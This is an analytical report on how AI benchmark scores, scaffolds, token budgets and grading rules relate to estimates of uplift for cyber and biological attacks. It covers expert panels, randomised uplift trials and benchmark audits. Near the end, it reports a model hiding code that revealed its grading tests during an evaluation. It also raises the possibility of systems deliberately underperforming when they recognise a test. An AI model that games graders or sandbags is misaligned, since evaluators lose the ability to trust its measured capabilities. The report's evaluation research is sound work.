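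The expert who gave the same value at every anchor may have reasoned more soundly. If that expert saw no link between the benchmark and the node, the modellers should look for another indicator.

The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly level. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit. The size of the estimates may also contribute. If one expert always expects twice as many attacks as another, their estimates differ by 100 when the lower one is 100, and by 1,000 when it is 1,000.

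Disagreement about quantities has a large effect on the total. If eight experts expect harm to double and one expects it to rise fiftyfold, the average rise is more than sevenfold, which none of them expects. In Murray and colleagues' results, too, the average harm lies above the middle half of the simulated outcomes.

The experts' ranges tended to be wider for answers further from the group's average, but the correlation was weak, with a mean of 0.38. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the group was right because, as Murray and colleagues note, all the experts might be far from the truth.

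Agreement can come from shared information or shared mistakes. These nine people read the same scenario, baselines and task descriptions, and they attended the same meeting. If the errors of *n* experts have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. With nine experts and a correlation of 0.5, which is an invented figure, the result is 1.8. Asking 100 such experts would raise it only to 2. A narrow spread of answers would then say little about how close the average is to the truth.

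The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, though their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The agreement on probabilities is useful to someone who wants a cheap substitute for a human panel, but it doesn't show that either set of estimates is right, because the models may have learned the same published views that the humans hold.

### The objection to single probabilities

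If nobody has data linking a score to uplift, it is debatable whether experts should state a probability at all. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability mixes uncertainty from randomness with uncertainty from ignorance. His example is a die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a star. One side out of six certainly has one, so it is 1/6.
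- *Plausibility* is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides certainly have none, so it is 4/6.
- *Probability*, estimated from the three visible sides, is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and it disappears once someone has seen all six sides. Lohn proposes recording an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). He converts them into a probability with

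$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

Applied to the pilot, this could change what the dispute is about. The following invented numbers reproduce typical final answers to the hardest task:

| | *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A expert | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.94 |
| Group B expert | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 38% | 0.77 |

These two experts see equally strong evidence that the attackers will succeed. They disagree about the evidence that the attackers will fail, such as the messiness of real operations, and both say they know little. A reader who sees only their figures, 70% and 38%, can't tell whether the experts are sure of them.

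The method's results depend on its assumptions. Lohn's formula assumes that the unknown sides of the die resemble the known ones. Someone who gave each unknown side an even chance of having a star would get 5/12 instead of 1/3. Combining experts is harder. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 0.32 if the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, but 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the combination rule, if the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, so Lohn suggests a third method for people who have read the same material.

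He acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical results and that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to estimate accurately as probabilities. He recommends keeping probabilities and asking two more questions, about the strength of the evidence for the event and against it.

A risk model would magnify the ignorance. If each of five attack steps has a Belief of 0.3 and a Plausibility of 0.9, and the evidence on each step is independent, the whole attack has a Belief of 0.002 and a Plausibility of 0.59. This range may reflect the evidence accurately, but it would not help a company choose between two safeguards.

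Lohn mainly objects to assigning a probability to existential catastrophe. He considers cyber intrusions common enough for statistics, so probability often suits them. This supports the baselines in SaferAI's models more than the uplift, because past attacks give some evidence of how often criminals succeed without AI, but not of how much more often they would succeed with a system that can solve Frog WAF. SaferAI's later format, with a range and a stated confidence, conveys some of the experts' ignorance but doesn't separate evidence for success from evidence against it.

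Murray and colleagues defend the use of explicit numbers, arguing that they let experts find exactly where they disagree. The pilot partly supports this, since both groups could have agreed that AI "may provide some help" to malware developers without anyone noticing that one meant 13 percentage points and the other almost 47. Jackson, Lohn and colleagues add that estimates that differ greatly in size can still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful.

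The experts' estimates showed that they disagreed about the harder tasks, but their written and spoken reasons explained why. Future organisers could ask for a separate estimate at each stage: how far the skill carries over, how many groups could use it, how often it would remove the obstacle and how often defences would still stop the attack. They could add Lohn's two questions about evidence at the stage where the experts differ most. Researchers could then use the answers to choose which uplift study to run, since an experiment with novice users could settle a dispute about who can use AI but not one about how well companies defend themselves.

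## Experiments that test whether scores predict uplift

The two groups in SaferAI's pilot ended 34 points apart on how likely criminals were to succeed with a system that can solve Frog WAF. No experiment has shown which group was closer. In biology and software development, though, researchers have measured how much AI systems with high benchmark scores helped people, and in two cases they collected predictions before anyone knew the result.

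### A laboratory trial with novices

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether models of that generation helped people with almost no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 76 novices to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

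Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a full laboratory, safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no technical instruction. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The team had picked the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, so if such scores translated directly into help for novices, the trial should have found a large effect.

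Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Nine successes are too few to estimate the ratio of the two rates precisely; the team puts it at 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also completed this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them more people succeeded with AI than without it.

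Because so few people finished, the team also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than their preregistered comparison.

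Applying the factor of 1.42 to three successive steps would nearly triple the estimated chance of completing all of them (1.42³ ≈ 2.9), a larger increase than any in the interval for the actual three-task sequence. To multiply correctly, a risk modeller would need the gain on each task among people who have already completed the earlier ones. Those people are probably more able than average and may need the help less.

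### What forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues' 77 forecasters predicted the completion rates for the three core tasks before the results were known. The organisers had made their own assumptions when they decided how many people to recruit. The last two columns of this table follow from the first two:

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
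| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Organisers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do, both with and without AI. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval of about −9 to +6 percentage points for the difference between the success rates with and without AI, which excludes the 15 points that the median forecaster expected. But the interval for the ratio of the two rates extends to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.25, so AI may well have more than doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the completion rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

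The virologists gave the worst forecasts of the two success rates, but the ratio between their median forecasts was the smallest of any group in the table and the closest to the measured ratio. An expert can therefore misjudge how hard a task is for novices and still have a reasonable idea of what AI adds. Parry and colleagues caution that their groups were small, and none of the differences between them is statistically significant. The distinction matters for SaferAI because its experts receive the baseline and judge only the change. A correct baseline would have removed some, but not all, of the error in these forecasts.

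In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. After learning the result, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts assume slow progress, and an analysis of what went wrong in 2025 suggests they may be too low.

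### Where the help was lost

Novices gained far more from much the same models when they worked on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems from eight benchmarks to ten people without a science background and 47 with a background in science or engineering. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with results for experts, novices with AI beat experts who had the internet but no AI.

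This study measures uplift on the benchmark itself, so it shows that novices can get good answers from a model but does not show that they can act on them. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which means that people sometimes ignored, misunderstood or failed to ask for what the model could provide.

Hong and colleagues suggest two similar explanations for their result. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement instead of describing it in text.

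Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence in the participants' conversations and notebooks against the view that hands-on skill is the barrier, however high a model scores on benchmarks. One of the core tasks begins with a choice of materials and method that people can make entirely on a computer. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the bench.

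The notebooks show that many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people worked from a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve of them succeeded at the bench, which is about 41% of the 29 and 21% of the 56. The models had often given wrong advice about which materials to use. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial could find more uplift.

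An expert who estimates an attacker's chance of success from a capability score may therefore err in either direction. If experts wrote the test questions, the score may overstate how much the model helps a novice. But a trial in which a model gave little help may understate what the next model offers, if the failures came from errors that the next model doesn't make. The 2025 trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can spot bad advice. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not test whether anybody would cause harm.

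Some newer studies compare two AI systems rather than AI with no AI. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by the company Reflection, which tested whether novices could better plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with its Beam model than with a rival model, Kimi K3. Assessors checked the written plans against 14 features that a workable plan should have. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant. With more participants, this design would be suitable for mapping scores to harm, because it can show whether people do better with the higher-scoring system.

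### Developers who expected to be faster

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a similar test on software development. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), it recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then chose at random whether they could use AI for that task. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers to predict the effect.

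The table shows how long a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take with it. The last two rows come from METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' prediction | 76 |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured, first experiment | 119 |
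| Measured, second experiment, returning developers | 82 (95% interval 62 to 109) |
| Measured, second experiment, new developers | 96 (95% interval 85 to 109) |

The outside experts, who had to infer the effect on other people's work, were further off than the developers. The experts on SaferAI's panels are in the same position, since they judge criminals whose work they have never done. Even after finishing the tasks, the developers believed AI had saved them time, so experience with a tool doesn't by itself correct a wrong impression of its value. Hong and colleagues' novices were better judges in this respect. Those with AI thought it less helpful in week 8 than in week 2, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

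METR (2026) concludes that the AI of late 2025 probably sped developers up rather than slowing them down, but that its data cannot establish by how much. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the second experiment unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who did take part were probably the ones who gained least from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not accurately time people who ran several AI agents at once.

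METR (2025) had already judged "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" to be a more reliable lesson from the first experiment than "AI slows down developers".

People who misjudge the size of an effect can still have some idea of where it is largest. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 6% across all tasks in the second experiment, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit. The developers could partly tell which tasks suited AI. If security experts are similar, their panel's curve could rise in the right places but still be much too high or too low throughout.

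In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR thinks this may be because the staff had its earlier findings in mind. If so, seeing one's predictions fail makes later ones more cautious, though not necessarily more accurate.

At Anthropic, forecasts were wrong in both directions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

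In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated those guesses as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. But the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's figure is weaker evidence than a trial's would be, because it comes from company data instead of a randomised experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the figure makes it hard to assume that experts always overestimate AI.

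METR has since tried a design that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and spent eight hours making a program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. Researchers could repeat this with five models of increasing benchmark score and compare the measured curve with the experts' estimates.

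### Human trials and simulated networks in cyber security

There seems to be no published trial of people attacking computer systems with and without AI that is large enough to test SaferAI's estimates. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on defense, in which participants repair flawed code. Each person repairs two programs by hand and two with a language model, with at most 30 minutes per program. They can run a set of visible tests as often as they like, but hidden tests check the final version for repairs that only appear to work. An experiment on attackers would need a similar safeguard, because a model's output may lead a novice to believe that an attack has succeeded when it hasn't.

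How many participants such an experiment needs depends on whose predictions it tests. Suppose 25% of participants succeed without AI, as in the pilot's baseline. If AI raised this to 38%, as Group B expected for the hardest task, researchers would need roughly 200 people with AI and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI raised it to 72%, as Group A expected, about 15 with AI and 15 without would be enough. A fairly small trial could therefore show that Group A was badly wrong about people like the participants, who would probably be students or junior professionals, not an experienced criminal group.

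The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested AI systems by themselves on tasks that resemble a real attack more than competition puzzles do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one of these tests, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network. To steal data from a protected database, the system must complete 32 steps, including exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords and moving between computers. It has standard hacking tools and may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

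In the original evaluation, Folkerts and colleagues found that with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, completed 9.8. GPT-4o had also solved only 12.5% of Cybench, so a low score on single tasks went with a poor result on the network. This is weak support for using single tasks as an indicator, because newer models do better on nearly every test, and ranking the models by release date would predict much the same order. Comparing models released at about the same time, or with similar Cybench scores, would be more informative, because it would show whether small differences on one test recur on the other.

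Even if the order matched perfectly, a mapping would still need the distances. Suppose, as a simplification, that a system has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps, independently of the others:

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

A system that solves 98% of comparable single tasks would complete the whole attack about 15 times as often as one that solves 90%, even though their benchmark scores look similar. An expert who has only the single-task scores would have to work out this difference unaided.

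The network test also differs from a real attack. No human attacker takes part, so it can't measure how much a criminal group gains from the system, and no defenders respond to the intrusion. Results depend on the token budget too. Folkerts and colleagues found that raising it from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

### Uplift studies as calibration questions

Uplift studies whose results are not yet public work well as *calibration questions*, which organisers use to check how good an expert's probabilities are. Organisers already know the answers to these questions or soon will, so they can score the expert's predictions. They can't score an estimate of how often ransomware groups would succeed with a system that solves Frog WAF, because nobody will observe the answer.

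The experts would receive a description of the study and the AI system's benchmark results in the same form as in the real questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that researchers use "uplift" in several senses and recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the participants and the comparison instead. A question that follows this advice might read: "Two hundred computer-science students each have 20 hours to break into a test network. Half of them, chosen at random, may use an AI system that reliably solves Cybench tasks of up to 42 minutes and few harder ones. What percentage of each half will succeed?"

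The experts could answer with a range, much as they do in SaferAI's procedure. A standard way to score a range from *l* to *u* is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,m$$

where *m* is the distance by which the result misses the range (zero if it falls inside) and *α* is the probability that the expert leaves outside it. Low scores are good. Suppose that three invented experts had given 80% ranges for the novices with AI in the biology trial, where the result was 5.2%:

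| Range | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 45% | 35 | 4.8 | 83 |
| 3% to 60% | 57 | 0 | 57 |
| 2% to 12% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The second expert does better than the first by admitting more doubt, and the third does best by being both precise and right. The organisers should set the same confidence level for everyone, say 80%, because experts who choose their own, as in SaferAI's format, can improve their scores by stating less confidence than they feel.

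A study's result can also differ from the true effect by chance. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 13%. The organisers should ask experts to predict the result the study will report, so that they can allow for chance in their ranges. They should also score the baseline and the uplift separately. Otherwise an expert would lose marks for misjudging how well novices do without AI, a question that is not part of SaferAI's procedure.

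Parry and colleagues have come closest to doing this. They collected predictions of an unpublished uplift study's results and scored them on 12 questions. The most accurate fifth of respondents were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. These 15 had given a median probability of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel.

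But Parry and colleagues did not vary the AI system's benchmark score, and they do not report giving scores to the respondents as evidence. Their results therefore show how well people predicted one trial, not how well they predict uplift from scores. Twelve questions about the same trial also provide much less evidence of forecasting skill than twelve trials would, because a forecaster who happens to be pessimistic about novices will do well on most of them. Nobody appears to have used uplift studies to test experts on questions conditioned on scores, or to give more accurate experts more weight, as volcanologists do using other calibration questions.

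The main obstacle is the shortage of studies. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author proposes running such trials every six months to check what the benchmarks mean, and found predictions registered in advance very useful as a reference point. At two trials a year, a panel would need several years to build a meaningful record. Smaller experiments like METR's pilot could supply more questions, provided the organisers collect predictions before the results are known and publish the results whatever they are.

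Simulated experts would be quicker to test. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of five language-model "experts" estimate cybersecurity benchmark results that the researchers had withheld. For Cybench, the panel estimated one AI system's score from a description of that system and the scores of the others. Across three benchmarks, the estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the actual results. On Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative when the researchers hid what the systems and the benchmark were.

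These figures measure how well one benchmark result can be predicted from others. They don't measure uplift or harm, which a score-to-harm mapping needs. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a constant error, since estimates that are always 20 points too high correlate perfectly with the truth. In one comparison, Lorenz and Fritz also found that a simulated panel differed from a human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. As with SaferAI's simulated experts, this agreement doesn't show that either panel is right.

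Researchers could use the same method, at little cost, to test the harder question of whether uplift can be predicted from scores. Lorenz and Fritz used two models whose training data ended in September 2024 and January 2025, before the biology trial began. Researchers could give such models the benchmark scores of mid-2025 and the design of the trial, ask what percentage of novices would succeed in each group, and compare the answers with the actual rates of 5.2% and 6.6%.

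## Why one score can stand for different capabilities

A benchmark score depends not only on the model but also on the scaffold in which testers ran it, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the rule for marking answers. Companies usually publish scores next to a model's name, as if they depended on the model alone. The same name can also cover versions with different capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only the later version completed the second of AISI's two simulated attacks.

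### One attempt or ten

Suppose that a system has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

"Can solve the task" could mean that a system succeeds on 20% of single attempts or that the same system has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Participants in SaferAI's pilot asked which meaning to use, and Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were answering with slightly different assumptions. The later requirement of success in more than nine out of ten runs helps only if everyone knows how many attempts each run allows. If each run allows ten, a system with a 21% chance of success per attempt meets the requirement.

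GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, far below the nine-in-ten standard. But if its true success rate is 30%, someone who could make ten independent attempts on such a network would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

An average over many tasks doesn't reveal how much retries would help. These three invented systems all score 20% with one attempt per task:

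| Chance of success on each attempt | Score with one attempt | Score with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 20% | 89% |
| 40% on half the tasks, none on the rest | 20% | 50% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, none on the rest | 20% | 20% |

Testers need repeated results for each task to distinguish between different capabilities that produce the same score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), British, Australian and EU testers used ten attempts in their cybersecurity tests, which included Cybench, and extrapolated to other numbers of attempts.

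Real attackers may not get ten attempts, since failures can set off alarms. If each failure carries a 10% risk that the defenders notice and shut the attackers out, the chance of success within ten attempts is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} (0.8 \times 0.9)^k \times 0.2 \approx 0.69$$

With a 50% risk, it is only 33%. Retries therefore help most with work that attackers can do on their own computers, such as writing malware and testing it against security products.

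Modellers also have to avoid counting retries twice. The risk equation multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a modeller counts ten tries as ten attempts and also uses the 89%, the model predicts almost nine successes instead of two.

### The same model in a different scaffold

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of improving a model after its training, such as better prompts, access to tools and software that picks the best of several answers. It expresses each gain as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. A score from a model's release can therefore become out of date even if the model doesn't change.

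Cybench scores varied with the scaffold even in 2024. In the creators' own tests, models solved no tasks longer than 11 minutes, but in a scaffold built by British and American government testers, several of the same models reliably solved most tasks of up to 32 minutes. The estimated uplift from the AI of that time, based on the pilot's averages, is therefore either three points or eight, depending on which test is used. Other settings may also have differed, so the scaffold might not explain the whole gap.

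Some scaffolds limit a system's performance for mundane reasons. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites researchers at Transluce who raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing software packages that the standard scaffold lacked.

Memory can affect a score much more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model did badly on it. The official scaffold, or "harness", deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

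OpenAI has an obvious interest in high scores. But ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found a similar gap when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. These are some of the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

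| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best result also cost less, about $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000, so an attacker wouldn't need a larger budget to benefit.

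Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, a technology news site that had published this comparison itself, pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. For estimating what attackers could do, the Provider Adapter result is probably the better guide, since OpenAI uses the same memory features in its own products. But the test uses puzzle games rather than hacking tasks, so the size of the gap between the two results is weak evidence of how far a better scaffold would raise a Cybench score.

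### The computing budget

AISI's *More compute, more capability* directly measures how the token budget affects results on hacking tests. It estimates that the best systems complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours when the budget is 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when it is 50 million.

Many attackers could afford the larger token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The ransomware group in SaferAI's model hopes to get around $100,000 from each victim. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Around 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

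A tight token budget mostly affects the hardest tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a system needs grows roughly as the time a skilled human needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If this holds for first solve times on Cybench, the pilot's 330-minute task takes about four to eight times as many tokens as its 42-minute task. A system that could solve both might run out of tokens on the longer one. The testers would then record the 42-minute anchor, where the experts' average estimate in the pilot was 36%, instead of the 330-minute anchor, where it was 58.2%.

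Newer models generally gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed token budget may understate each generation's capabilities by more than the last. But on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a system can check its own work, as it can when it runs an attack and sees whether the attack worked.

Testers can also supply that check themselves. In the main experiment of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, models could submit up to 999 answers to a task. In one set of runs, the model learned whether each answer was right, and in another it received only an acknowledgment. The feedback mattered most on a test of expert knowledge and on a software-repair benchmark. The cybersecurity runs included feedback on success. That feedback suits attack steps where criminals can see the result,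 such as gaining administrator rights. It suits ransom negotiation less well, because victims remember the demands they have already refused.

The best budget for a test depends on the attacker in the scenario, since results at larger budgets are more relevant to attackers with more resources. Mappings for state hackers and for amateurs might therefore need different scores for the same model.

### What counts as a success

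Even after the runs are over, the marking rule can change the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human time, that a system completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same scaffold. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the task. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

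| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval is wide because excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

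METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for measuring how well a system writes software, but is less clearly right for modelling cyberattacks. A system that breaks into the marking program has not done the task, but it has found and used a weakness in somebody else's software, which is what an attacker wants to do. Evaluators who count such a run as a failure should at least report what the system did.

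An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a lot about the evaluation environment, though this isn't in itself evidence that the model held back. If a system does hold back, giving it more tokens and a better scaffold may not reveal its full ability.

### Memorised answers and faulty graders

Scores can also be too high. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites an evaluation in which agents working on Cybench found online write-ups with the exact answers. A system that copies an answer from a web page gets the same score as one that breaks into the server. Copying doesn't help criminals, because nobody has published a solution for their victim's network.

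OpenAI's audits of two software benchmarks in 2026 show how common such problems can be. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which an AI system must repair or extend open-source software, and hidden tests check the result. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. If nobody could honestly pass the 82 flawed tasks, a system that solved all the others would score about 84%.

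The audit also found errors that can make scores too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one task included details from the software's release notes, such as a setting that the tests required but the task description left out. OpenAI then probed models from three companies, including its own. All could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks, so they had evidently seen those tasks in training.

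OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then retracted the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests rejected correct work, and others checked too little to catch incomplete work. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had found some models copying solutions from the projects' recorded history.

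There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. A test that rejects correct work can lower any system's score, but memorised answers raise only the scores of systems trained on them, so this contamination can rank a weaker system above a stronger one.

### Averaging over the hidden capability

All these problems have the same mathematical repair. Let *C* be the system's capability, here the hardest task that attackers could get it to solve reliably with the scaffold and budget available to them. Nobody observes *C*. Evaluators observe a score *B* under test conditions *T*, and the probability of harm is an average over the capabilities that could lie behind that score:

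$$P(\text{harm} \mid B, T) = \sum_{c} P(\text{harm} \mid C = c)\; P(C = c \mid B, T)$$

Suppose that a system reaches the pilot's 123-minute anchor in a test with a simple scaffold. The experts' average there is 35.4%. The evaluators think there is a 60% chance that a better scaffold would lift it to the 244-minute anchor, where the average is 48.2%. Then

$$0.4 \times 35.4\% + 0.6 \times 48.2\% = 43.1\%$$

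The formula can also lower an estimate. If a system scores at the 244-minute anchor but there is a 30% chance that it memorised the answers and really belongs at 42 minutes, the estimate falls from 48.2% to 44.5% (0.7 × 48.2% + 0.3 × 36%).

It is better to average the probabilities than to average the capability first and read one probability off the curve, because the two methods can give different answers. If a system is equally likely to belong at 42 minutes or at 330, the probabilities at those anchors average 47.1%. The two times average 186 minutes, where a straight line between the neighbouring anchors gives 42.1%.

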